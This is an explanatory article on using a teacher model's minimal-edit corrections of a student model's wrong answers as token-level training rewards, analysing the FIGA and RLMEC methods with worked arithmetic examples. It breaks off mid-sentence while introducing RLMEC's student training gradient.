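# Minimal-edit rewriting by a teacher model as a source of token-level rewards

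## Token-level rewards and edit distance

Minimal-edit rewriting trains a language model on its own mistakes. When the model being trained, the student, answers a question incorrectly, another model, the teacher, corrects the answer while changing as little of it as possible. The teacher is usually stronger than the student and often sees a known correct solution. A program compares the two versions, and training lowers the probability of the words the teacher changed. The best-known scheme of this kind is RLMEC, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) and modelled on the way a schoolteacher corrects homework.

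Most reinforcement learning on language models gives each answer a single score, regardless of length. A teacher's edits provide a more detailed signal because they also show which parts of the answer were wrong, provided the teacher changed only those parts.

### Reinforcement learning on tokens

Language models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give 50,000 to 200,000 entries as typical vocabulary sizes. At that size most English words are single tokens, rarer words break into several, and long numbers split into chunks of three digits. To write an answer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of an entire answer is therefore a product:

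$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student with parameters $\theta$.

In reinforcement learning the student samples answers of its own, known as rollouts, and some procedure scores them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update that follows in this general form:

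$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely, and $\Psi_t$ is a score. A positive score makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative score makes it less likely. A negative score moves probability to the other tokens, mostly those that were already likely, without indicating which one should replace $y_t$. This is one reason to add an imitation term to the training loss, which trains the student to copy the corrected answer.

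Two algorithms for turning scores into updates recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works with the advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better a token turned out than expected. An additional model, the value function, supplies the expectation at each token. PPO also limits the size of each update. It takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's new probability to its old one and maximises

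$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

so that the push on a token stops once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value function. The student answers the same question several times, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

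$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ then receives the same $A_i$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the student on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, without a separate reward model.

### One score for a whole answer

The reward itself usually comes from one of two places. A scalar reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, where people preferred one of the two. As Lambert explains, the training treats the difference between the two numbers as a prediction of the preference:

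$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero.

Mathematics allows a simpler reward, called a verifier reward, in which a rule compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this area, describes the discovery that such rewards suffice without a reward model as the breakthrough behind the reasoning models of the DeepSeek-R1 generation. A verifier has no learned preferences for the student to exploit, but it ignores everything before the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still receives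 a 1.

With either source, one number has to serve for the whole text. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem: which of the tokens deserve the credit or the blame? Take a question about how many apples Tom keeps, and suppose that the student answers:

> Tom has 15 apples and gives away 6. 15 - 6 = 8. The answer is 8.

This answer has 17 tokens, counting each word, number and arithmetic sign as one and leaving out the full stops. The set-up and the choice of subtraction are right, but the result is wrong, so a verifier returns 0. Suppose the student samples four answers in this wording, two with 8 in both places and two with the correct 9. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. All 17 tokens of a wrong answer receive −1, including "Tom" and "apples".

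Chen and colleagues criticize rewards of this sort because the unimportant parts of an answer take up much of the training signal, and because text shared by a correct and an incorrect answer gets pushed in opposite directions. Both criticisms are fair, but the apple group also shows why GRPO works at all. The four answers are identical up to the equals sign, so the pushes on each of those tokens (+1, +1, −1 and −1) add up to zero. The first token to receive a net push is the 8 or the 9, where the mistake is, so comparing answers does locate an error when their wording coincides.

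The text of two rollouts rarely coincides for long. Once they diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, so the pushes on those tokens no longer cancel exactly. In the wrong apple answers, the harmless words "The answer is" follow an 8 and get a push of −1 that nothing offsets. This noise should average out over enough rollouts, and the number needed presumably grows with the length of the answers. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter answers. According to the survey, an easy school problem takes about 500 tokens and a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more.

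Some established methods give a finer signal. PPO's value function gives different tokens different advantages, although Lambert notes that researchers have not settled on best practices for learning one from a language model. An outcome reward model can predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct, but its training labels come only from that answer. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, which requires people or an automated method to label the steps.

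Rewriting gets its labels from the correction itself. It relies on the observation in *Edit, Don't Imitate* (Ye, Deng and colleagues, 2026) that a wrong answer is rarely wrong throughout, and that the error is often in a few short stretches of text. If so, a correction can be short too, and the places where it differs from the original can substitute for step labels.

### Levenshtein alignment

To turn a correction into token-level rewards, we need a rule for matching the tokens of the original and corrected texts. The usual choice is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-token additions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other.

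A table yields the answer. Let $D[i,j]$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of the original and the first $j$ tokens of the rewrite. Turning $i$ tokens into an empty text takes $i$ deletions, and building $j$ tokens from nothing takes $j$ additions, so $D[i,0]=i$ and $D[0,j]=j$. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

$$D[i,j] = \min \begin{cases} D[i-1,j] + 1 & \text{(delete)}\\ D[i,j-1] + 1 & \text{(add)}\\ D[i-1,j-1] + c & \text{(keep or substitute)} \end{cases}$$

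The term $c$ is 0 if the two tokens are the same and 1 if they differ. The last cell holds the distance. Tracing the route with the smallest total back from that cell to the start gives an alignment, which marks each token as kept, deleted, added or substituted.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with letters, turning "intention" into "execution" in five edits. They delete the i, replace the first n with e and the first t with x, keep the e, insert a c, replace the next n with u and keep "tion".

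Assigning a reward to each mark turns the alignment into a training signal. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) penalises the tokens of the original answer that the rewrite deletes or substitutes, and leaves the kept ones alone. Added tokens exist only in the rewrite, so when a student skips a necessary step, there may be no token to penalise, and the student can learn about the omission only by imitating the rewrite.

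There can also be more than one alignment with the fewest edits. Suppose a student writes "15 - 6 - 6 = 3" and the teacher corrects it to "15 - 6 = 9". The edit distance is 3, from two deletions and a substitution, but the deleted tokens can be either the first "- 6" or the second. Only the second was a mistake, since the first subtraction was correct. The distance is the same either way, so the tokens marked as deleted depend on how the software breaks ties.

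### Corrective and stylistic edits

Two teachers now correct the apple answer. One changes only the two wrong numbers:

> Tom has 15 apples and gives away 6. 15 - 6 = 9. The answer is 9.

The other also gets everything right, but in different words:

> Tom starts with 15 apples and hands out 6, leaving 15 - 6 = 9. So he has 9.

Counting words as before, and again leaving out punctuation, the alignments with the student's answer come out as follows.

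| | Only the numbers changed | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the rewrite | 17 | 19 |
| Kept | 15 | 9 |
| Substituted | 2 | 8 |
| Added | 0 | 2 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 |
| Levenshtein distance | 2 | 10 |
| Penalised tokens of the student's answer | 8, 8 | has, gives, away, 8, The, answer, is, 8 |

The changes from 8 to 9 are corrective edits, because without them the answer would still be wrong. An answer counts as wrong here if it contains a false equation, even if the last line is right. Replacing "gives away" with "hands out" is a stylistic edit, a change of wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In the reworded version, six of the eight penalised tokens come from stylistic edits. Levenshtein distance treats both kinds of edit the same, since swapping "The" for "So" adds 1 to the distance, as does swapping 8 for 9.

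"Minimal" can describe either the alignment or the rewrite. The alignment is always minimal, because it is computed as the smallest set of edits that turns one given text into the other. The rewrite is minimal only if the teacher made the smallest adequate correction. The reworded answer has a minimal alignment with the original but is still a poor guide to what went wrong.

Even this poor guide is narrower than a verifier reward, which penalises all 17 tokens, but the verifier's noise is more likely to average out. Under GRPO, the phrase "gives away" will appear in both right and wrong answers, so the pushes on it should largely cancel over many rollouts. If a teacher habitually prefers "hands out", its edits will push the student towards that phrasing every time, and part of the apparent correction signal would only teach the teacher's style. How much harm this does is an empirical question.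 It might do little more than waste some training, or it might crowd out the corrections.

The same worry applies when the teacher doesn't rewrite the student's text. In on-policy distillation, the teacher assigns probabilities to the tokens of the student's own rollout, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Ye and colleagues point out that a low probability may reflect the student's phrasing rather than a mistake.

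Even the ideal two-token correction has a weakness, because edits mark the consequences of a mistake as well as the mistake itself. The 8 in "15 - 6 = 8" is an arithmetic error, but the 8 in the last sentence is consistent with the line before it. Penalizing the second 8 therefore discourages consistency along with the wrong number.

Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether the instruction to edit minimally keeps stylistic changes out of the signal. Counting corrective and stylistic edits in teachers' rewrites, with and without the instruction, would test this directly. The second is whether the signal trains better models than a single score per answer, especially on mathematics and question answering. Testing this requires changing only the reward while keeping the student, the training questions and any imitation term the same. Without that control, a student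 that improves may have learned mostly from copying corrected answers, with little contribution from the token-level penalties.

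## FIGA: ChatGPT revisions turned into token weights

FIGA (Guo and colleagues, November 2023) applies the idea without reinforcement learning. ChatGPT revises a fixed set of the student's answers before training starts, and the edits set the token weights in an ordinary fine-tuning loss. An earlier paper, *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022), computed the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn an immoral response into an acceptable one, but it trained GPT-2 to write those edits out as text and did not use them to weight tokens.

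FIGA's main result is a modest improvement over PPO. Its ablation of the penalty is more informative because it changes only which edits training penalises.

### From bad answers to revisions

The student is Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Guo and colleagues gave it questions from five public datasets, which mix conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness with general instructions and include a reference answer for each question. A public scalar reward model scored Alpaca's answer and the reference answer. A question stayed in the training set only if Alpaca's answer scored below 1, the reference scored above 3 and the gap exceeded 3.5. No rule-based verifier, like those used in mathematics, checks whether an answer is right.

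ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) then received the question, Alpaca's answer and the reference. It first chose the answer's worst fault from four options: inaccurate content, missing detail, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful or off-topic text. It then revised the answer using a prompt written for that fault.

The prompts for the first three faults all require a low edit distance, but they differ in what else they allow. For inaccurate content, ChatGPT was told to replace the wrong material and keep the structure. For missing detail, it could also replace "synonymous content" with the reference's wording. For poor structure, it was told to rephrase the answer along the lines of the reference. Because the last two prompts allow changes of wording or layout, the data will contain stylistic edits even if ChatGPT followed its instructions perfectly. Some of these edits may be legitimate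 corrections, since an open-ended answer can be wrong in its layout.

This produced 17,333 examples and cost an estimated $21.45. The average reward score was −1.07 for Alpaca's answers, 1.78 for the revisions and 3.94 for the references. The revisions therefore closed a little over half of the gap, and they took about half as many edits as replacing the answers with the references would have.

### The loss

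Levenshtein alignment marks the tokens that differ, and the loss has one sum for each text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde r_t \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_t \hat r_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})$$

$\tilde y$ is the revision and $\hat y$ is the student's original answer. The first sum is the imitation term. Its weight $\tilde r_t$ is $\alpha$ for tokens that ChatGPT added or substituted and $\gamma$ for tokens it kept. The second sum is the penalty. Its weight $\hat r_t$ is $\beta$ for tokens that ChatGPT deleted or replaced and 0 for the rest. Guo and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$, so the kept tokens contribute to neither sum. In the apple problem with only the numbers corrected, the loss would reward the two 9s with weight 1, penalise the two 8s with weight 0.5 and ignore the other 15 tokens.

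Guo and colleagues describe these weights as a simplified version of PPO's advantage. Unlike PPO, FIGA trains on the same Alpaca answers throughout instead of generating new rollouts. It also lacks the clipping that stops PPO from pushing a token too far in one update, and its loss as written can keep pushing down tokens that have already become very unlikely.

Guo and colleagues also limit the penalty to edited tokens whose negative log-likelihood under the student is below 0.6, citing earlier reports that training on negative examples is unstable. This threshold corresponds to a probability above $e^{-0.6}$, or about 55%, so the student gave each penalised token more probability than all the alternatives combined.

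### Results against fine-tuning and PPO

The table gives three of the seven measures in the main comparison and the average of all seven. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learns to copy good answers, with every token weighted equally.

| Method | Reward score | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no further training | 3.96 | 39.2 | 33.7 | 31.7 |
| SFT | 4.56 | 39.3 | 22.0 | 31.1 |
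| PPO, 17,333 examples | 4.06 | 39.6 | 30.1 | 31.5 |
| PPO, 84,908 examples | 4.54 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 33.1 |
| DPO | 4.23 | 40.1 | 34.8 | 32.7 |
| FIGA | 4.62 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 34.9 |

FIGA has the highest average, even compared with PPO using about five times as many examples. But the average combines different kinds of measures: percentages from multiple-choice tests, the reward score multiplied by ten, a bias score subtracted from 100, and two grades out of ten that ChatGPT gave to open-ended answers. An extra point of reward raises the average by 1.4, while an extra point on either ChatGPT grade raises it by only 0.14.

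About three quarters of FIGA's lead over SFT also comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. Without TruthfulQA, FIGA would average 33.7, and both SFT and the larger PPO run would average about 32.6. In a human evaluation on 30 prompts, three judges preferred FIGA to the larger PPO run 83% of the time and to SFT 57% of the time. The SFT result, 17 prompts out of 30, could easily be chance. None of the seven measures is devoted to mathematics, although some of MMLU's 57 subjects are mathematical. Chen and colleagues later found FIGA weak on question answering.

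The comparison with SFT is also confounded. Guo and colleagues describe SFT as training on the reference answers, so FIGA changes both the text that the student copies and the weights on its tokens. When they kept FIGA's weights but replaced ChatGPT's revisions with the references, the average fell to 31.1, the same as for SFT. The revised text therefore seems essential, even though the reward model rated the references much higher. A natural explanation is that the student learns more easily from text close to its own. The paper lacks a control run that trains the student on the whole revision with equal weight on every token, which would show how much the revisions help by themselves.

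There is better evidence that the edit diff picks out useful tokens to copy. With the penalty switched off, copying only the added and substituted tokens averaged 34.2. When ChatGPT instead scored individual words for how much they improved the answer, two ways of using its scores averaged 31.4 and 31.6. With the penalty on, giving the kept tokens some weight by raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.3 lowered the average from 34.9 to 33.0.

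### Which edits to penalise

The ablation of the penalty keeps the student, the data and the imitation term fixed. Only the set of penalised tokens changes.

| Edited tokens penalised | Reward score | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deleted or substituted tokens | 3.01 | 28.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Only those with probability of about 55% or less | 3.80 | 30.2 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
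| None | 4.61 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 34.2 |
| Only those with probability above about 55% | 4.62 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 34.9 |

Penalising every edit made the model worse than Alpaca was before training. Its score of 28.1 on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, is close to guessing. It could still write passable text, and ChatGPT graded its open-ended answers slightly above Alpaca's. MMLU and TruthfulQA are scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, so a penalty that distorts those probabilities can ruin both scores without making the model's writing incoherent.

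Penalising only the less likely tokens lowered the average to 29.3, so they caused most of the damage. Guo and colleagues credit the filter with a gain of 6.8 points, but that is compared with penalising everything. Compared with no penalty, the gain is 0.7 points, all of it from TruthfulQA, since the changes on the other six measures roughly cancel out.

The TruthfulQA gain may well be real. The score rose with the penalty, from 37.0 without one to 38.3, 40.3 and 42.0 at $\beta$ = 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5. TruthfulQA also targets popular misconceptions, which are the kind of error a model makes confidently, so a penalty on confident errors should help there. But the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, and its results give little reason to think the penalty helps elsewhere. Most of FIGA's gain comes from the imitation term, and using the raw edit diff as a negative reward makes results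 worse.

### Style or instability

Stylistic edits may explain the harm. When several wordings would work, the student splits its probability among them, so the one it picks will often have a probability below 55%. The filter would therefore exempt many stylistic edits from the penalty.

It would be a crude way to remove them, though. In the reworded apple answer, the filter would probably keep the penalty on the "is" in "The answer is", because that token is highly predictable. It can also remove the wrong penalty when an edit corrects a mistake. Suppose the student gave 8 a probability of 50% after "15 - 6 =". The filter would remove the penalty on this 8, where the mistake occurred, and keep the one on the 8 in the last sentence, which the student repeated from the line before with near certainty.

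Style also doesn't easily explain why the harm comes mostly from the term that lowers probabilities. ChatGPT's stylistic substitutions enter the imitation term too, at twice the weight, and the model trained on that term alone scored 34.2. If noise from wording were the whole problem, it should have visibly hurt that model as well. This suggests that lowering probabilities is itself risky.

The logarithm in the penalty is one source of that risk. Each tenfold cut in a token's probability lowers the loss by the same amount, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that such a loss has no lower bound, and argues that training on it collapses because the gradient grows to infinity. The theorem overstates the problem because it takes the gradient with respect to the probability. A language model computes raw scores, called logits, and converts them into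 probabilities. The gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to a token's own logit is $1-\pi$, which never exceeds 1. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, a token's gradient scales with $1-\pi$ at every layer of the network.

So the push on a single token stays bounded, but a penalty gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, and is strongest when the token's probability is already near zero. Imitation, by contrast, weakens as the token's probability approaches one.

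Training also distorts the probabilities of the other tokens at the same position. Suppose the student gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 directly on the logits.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After penalising the first | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| After penalising the third | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

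Penalising the most likely token raises the probability of both alternatives, but penalising the 1% token makes the most likely token even more dominant and halves the probability of the second token, which might have been the right correction. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse as the penalised token gets rarer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly argues that, when training on preference pairs, lowering the probability of rejected answers is not harmful in itself, but the penalty should weaken once those answers are very unlikely. FIGA's filter applies the same principle with a hard cut-off.

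Some evidence for this explanation comes from training without a teacher's edits, where edit style cannot be the cause. Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of unlikely tokens in GRPO and improved a small Qwen model's results on logic puzzles by 35.9%. But they reduced both positive and negative updates, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

*TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, appears to contradict FIGA's filter. It trains on competition mathematics and treats an answer as wrong if it disagrees with the majority of the student's samples. It then penalises only about the less likely half of that answer's tokens, favouring positions where the student had little doubt. Penalising every token instead lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 54.7% to 50.0% on one competition and by one to two points on two others.

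The two results are compatible because unlikely tokens play different roles in the two systems. TTPO has no teacher to locate the mistake, and most of the likely tokens in a long wrong solution are presumably fine, so a low probability is a useful clue to an error. In FIGA, the edit diff already locates the mistake. TTPO also samples fresh answers and gives the penalty branch a weight of only 0.1. Still, its result shows that penalising unlikely tokens doesn't always ruin a model, and that the size and repetition of the penalty probably matter too.

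An experiment could test whether instability or style better explains the damage. Liu and colleagues' *RIFT* replaces $\log \pi$ with $\pi$ for negative examples. Applied to single tokens, this gives a gradient of $\pi(1-\pi)$ on the logit, which approaches zero as the token becomes unlikely. The same penalty could be applied to every edited token in FIGA's data, without the filter. It would still give large gradients to stylistic edits with probabilities between roughly 20% and 55%, which FIGA's filter removes. Instability would be the better explanation if the damage disappeared anyway, and style would be if much of it remained.

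## RLMEC: how the rewriting reward model is trained and used

FIGA uses ChatGPT to revise every answer in its training set and takes its token weights from the edit diff. RLMEC, which Chen and colleagues published two months later, uses a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 2, only to correct a sample of the student's wrong answers. It then trains a smaller model on these examples to make the same kind of correction, and uses that model's probabilities as the rewards. Chen and colleagues call the smaller model a generative reward model because it writes text, whereas a scalar reward model returns a number. RLMEC uses the edit diff only in its imitation term.

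### Claude 2's two tasks

The student first answers the training questions. Chen and colleagues select the wrong answers and give each one to Claude 2, along with the question and the reference solution.

Claude 2 first finds where the answer goes wrong. A program splits the text into steps at every full stop or question mark and numbers them from zero. Claude 2 must reply with only the number of the first wrong step, or the word "correct" if it finds no mistake. In the apple answer, step 0 restates the problem and step 1 is "15 - 6 = 8", so the reply should be 1. The prompt also includes a note that a method can differ from the reference solution's and still be correct.

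Claude 2 then rewrites the answer. Its prompt contains an instruction to correct the mistakes, the sentence "You should make minimal modifications," and several hand-made examples that each change only a few tokens. The "minimum editing constraint" in the paper's title consists of this sentence and these examples. The published algorithm does not discard rewrites that change too much or are still wrong.

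The published prompts leave some doubt about how the two tasks fit together. In the paper's equations, the rewriting task takes the first wrong step as an input, which would tell the rewriter to leave everything before it unchanged, but the printed rewriting prompt has no slot for that step. The prompt also lacks the remark about different methods, so only the request for minimal changes discourages the rewriter from replacing an unusual but sound method with the reference solution's. In Claude 2's version, the student's wrong answer appears in the slot labelled "Correct solution". This is probably a misprint, because the reward model's version has the reference solution there.

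Researchers still ask strong models to find the first mistake. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) includes a very similar prompt for GPT-o1. The prompt gives the model the question, the correct answer and the wrong reasoning, and asks only for a step number.

### A rewriter that starts as a copy of the student

The reward model starts from the same weights as the student. For question answering, both start from LLaMA 2 models that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned on the training questions. For mathematics, both start from MAmmoTH, a model other researchers had fine-tuned on mathematical problems. The experiments use versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

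The reward model is trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a single dataset that combines the examples from both tasks. Its input is the question, the reference solution and the wrong answer, and training raises the probability of Claude 2's reply. The reward model can then correct the rest of the student's answers without further calls to Claude 2.

A copy of the student can correct the student's mistakes because it is given the reference solution. It only has to find where the student's solution disagrees in substance with the reference and carry the correction through, which is much easier than solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found its corrections about as accurate as Claude 2's.

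The reference solution is therefore essential at some stages and absent from others:

| Stage | Model | Input | Reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | Student | Question | Not needed |
| Making example corrections | Claude 2 | Question and wrong answer | Needed |
| Learning to correct | Reward model | Question and wrong answer | Needed |
| Rewriting and scoring | Reward model | Question and student's answer | Needed |
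| Training the student | Student | Question | Not shown |
| Use after training | Student | Question | Not needed |

RLMEC needs a written-out solution to every question the student trains on, including those that Claude 2 never handles, whereas a verifier reward needs only the final answer. This restricts RLMEC to problems for which somebody has already written a solution.

In the code that Chen and colleagues released, the reward model rewrites and scores all the sampled answers before the student's training begins. The student therefore trains on answers from its earlier self, as in FIGA, and gets no feedback on any new kind of mistake it starts to make. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a fixed set in a related system that also trains on minimally edited corrections. Its students learned problems on which all 16 initial attempts had failed.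 Without fresh corrections, the balance between learning the new problems and keeping old abilities collapsed as the student drifted. RLMEC trains for a single pass through the data, so its student has less time to drift, but the fixed set probably still hurts it somewhat.

### Rewards from probabilities

To score an answer, RLMEC gives the reward model the rewriting prompt, followed by the student's original answer in place of a rewrite. It then records the probability that the reward model assigns to each token in the answer. This takes a single pass because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

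The token-level rewards depend on the reward model having learned from Claude 2's minimal rewrites, which copy most tokens from the original. A well-trained reward model therefore gives a high probability to repeating the student's token, except where a correction is needed. If Claude 2 had reworded the training examples freely, the reward model would spread its probability over many phrasings, and harmless words would score low along with the mistakes.

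The reward for token $\hat y_t$ of the student's answer $\hat y$ is

$$R_t = \mathrm{clip}\big(P_{\mathrm{RM}}(\hat y_t \mid x, s, \hat y, \hat y_{<t}) - 0.5,\; a,\; b\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $s$ is the reference solution and $P_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's probability under the rewriting prompt. The whole answer $\hat y$ is part of that prompt, and $\hat y_{<t}$ is the portion already fed in as the rewrite. The clip replaces values below $a$ with $a$ and values above $b$ with $b$. The limits are −0.1 and 0 for wrong answers, and 0 and 0.5 for right ones. Three probabilities show the effect:

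| Probability of the token | After subtracting 0.5 | Reward in a wrong answer | Reward in a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.97 | +0.47 | 0 | +0.47 |

RLMEC chooses the limits based on whether the whole answer is right, so it still uses the information in a verifier reward. The probabilities then determine which tokens that information applies to.

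In wrong answers, the clip makes the rewards nearly binary. A token with a probability of 0.4 or less gets the full penalty of −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.5 or more gets none. Suppose the reward model assigns the student's "gives" a probability of 0.35 and "hands out" a higher one. Before clipping, "gives" would score −0.15, less than a third as severe as the −0.48 of a plain error. After clipping, both score −0.1. The threshold can also penalise the token the reward model ranks highest, since a token with a probability of 0.45 may still be the most likely one. Stylistic preferences can therefore affect these rewards even without a diff, if the reward model does not reliably copy wording that needs no correction.

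In right answers, the reward varies little from token to token. If the reward model copies nearly every token with a probability of about 0.97, nearly every token receives about +0.47. At the start of training, this is equivalent to fine-tuning the student on its own correct answers with a weight of 0.47. The reward also pushes up the probability of common phrases in right answers but not in wrong ones. This removes the conflict that Chen and colleagues object to in scalar rewards, but unimportant words are still rewarded.

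Scoring by probability solves two problems that a diff does not. First, when the student omits a step, a good rewriter would give a high probability to starting that step, so whatever the student wrote at that point scores low. Second, two alignments can be equally short, as with the two subtractions in "15 - 6 - 6 = 3". The reward model works from left to right, and after "15 - 6" it should give an equals sign a higher probability than another minus sign, so the penalty should fall on the second minus sign.

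### Blame for a repeated error

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rewards by colouring the tokens in one example. The problem gives the series 1.25, 7.5, blank, 270, 1620 and asks for the missing number. The student correctly writes that each number is six times the previous one, then chooses B (65) over C (45). PPO with a scalar reward gives every token the same reward. PPO with a value function gives the earlier tokens lower rewards than the later ones, although the mistake comes at the end. Chen and colleagues interpret the colours as showing that only RLMEC's rewards track whether each token is correct.

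The student in the example also begins by thinking about the question "step by step", a harmless phrase missing from the reference solution. Diffing against a minimal rewrite instead of the reference would avoid penalising those three words.

But this is a single, easy case chosen by the method's inventors. The colours show rewards before clipping, so they include positive rewards for correct tokens that clipping would set to zero during training. The mistake is also the last token of the solution, so the example doesn't show how the reward model scores text that follows an error.

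In the apple answer, "The answer is 8" follows the error "15 - 6 = 8". A diff with the corrected version penalises both 8s. The reward model should also give the first 8 a low probability. If that probability is 0.02, the reward is −0.1. For the second 8, the reference solution makes 9 more likely, but the uncorrected "15 - 6 = 8" before it makes 8 more likely. The reward could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0, depending on which influence is stronger.

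Training gives the reward model little guidance on how to score tokens that follow a mistake. It learned from Claude 2's corrected texts, so if those corrections were sound, it never had to continue from an uncorrected error. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a similar conflict in on-policy distillation, where the teacher also assigns probabilities after the student's mistakes. The teacher's probability is split between tokens that continue the wrong path and tokens that turn back towards a correct one.

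For a penalty, it is probably better that the reward model accepts the final 8. Once the student learns to write "15 - 6 = 9", its habit of repeating the previous line's result will produce a correct answer, so that habit doesn't need to change. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues more generally about step-by-step rewards that later steps inherit an earlier error, so it is unclear what it means for one of them to be correct on its own. It therefore labels everything up to a given step as sound or unsound, which is equivalent to looking for the first error.

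Feedback on later tokens may also be wasted. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that, as the student learns, it becomes less likely to produce the wrong beginning on which that feedback depended. Even so, their loss compares the wrong answer and its correction with a token diff, so it would penalise both 8s in the apple answer.

Penalising the final 8 has some merit, because the answer is wrong and a student that could recover from a slip would get more problems right. To recover, though, the student would first have to say that the subtraction was wrong. If it wrote only "The answer is 9" after "15 - 6 = 8", it would contradict itself, and a reader could no longer trust the working. Lowering the probability of 8 does not teach the student to point out its error, and neither does copying a rewrite in which the error never occurs.

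A waiter problem among Chen and colleagues' examples strengthens the case against the diff. A waiter had 12 customers, 15 left and 14 arrived. Before training, the student calculated 12-15=3, then 14+3=17, and answered 17, having lost a minus sign. A short correction would put "-3" in the first calculation, "14-3=11" in the second and 11 at the end. If each number and sign counts as a token, the diff adds a minus sign and replaces three tokens, the plus sign and both 17s. The added sign has no counterpart in the student's answer, so the diff penalises three consequences of the mistake but not the mistake itself. A rewriter that assigns most of its probability to a minus sign after "12-15=" would instead penalise the 3, where the answer went wrong.

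After RLMEC training, the student added the 14 new customers first and reached 11 without using a negative number. Students trained with two of the other methods still wrote 12-15=3. This is again a single case, and a minimal edit would not directly teach a new order of calculation.

Leaving later tokens unpunished is risky in on-policy distillation. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) argues that a teacher scoring after a wrong step cannot directly correct that step and may reinforce the path that follows. In its experiments, the student's accuracy on new problems fell even as its probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a single run of training directly on the reference solutions also lowered accuracy.

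RLMEC's upper limit of 0 for wrong answers guards against such reinforcement. Without the clip, a final 8 with a probability of 0.97 would receive a reward of +0.47. The clip reduces that reward to 0, so at worst the student learns nothing from the token.

The reward model may also score tokens unreliably after an error, missing new mistakes or penalising sound steps. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested how well teachers could finish mathematical solutions that Qwen3 students had begun. The results differed clearly between right and wrong solutions, so its method distils only the early part of a wrong one. RLMEC could do something similar without extra computation, because its reward model already learns to identify the first wrong step. If it dropped all penalties after that step, the final 8 would go unpenalised whatever its probability, but so would any unrelated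 later mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that scoring by probability can find where an error began. Ye and colleagues, who also score the student's answer as it stands, show one geometry solution in which the penalty falls within the phrase containing the first misreading of the diagram. A direct test for RLMEC would take wrong answers with an early mistake and record the reward model's probabilities for the mistake and for each number that depends on it.

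### Training the student

RLMEC puts the reward where PPO has the advantage. It has no value function and does not compare a reward with an expected one. The gradient for one answer is

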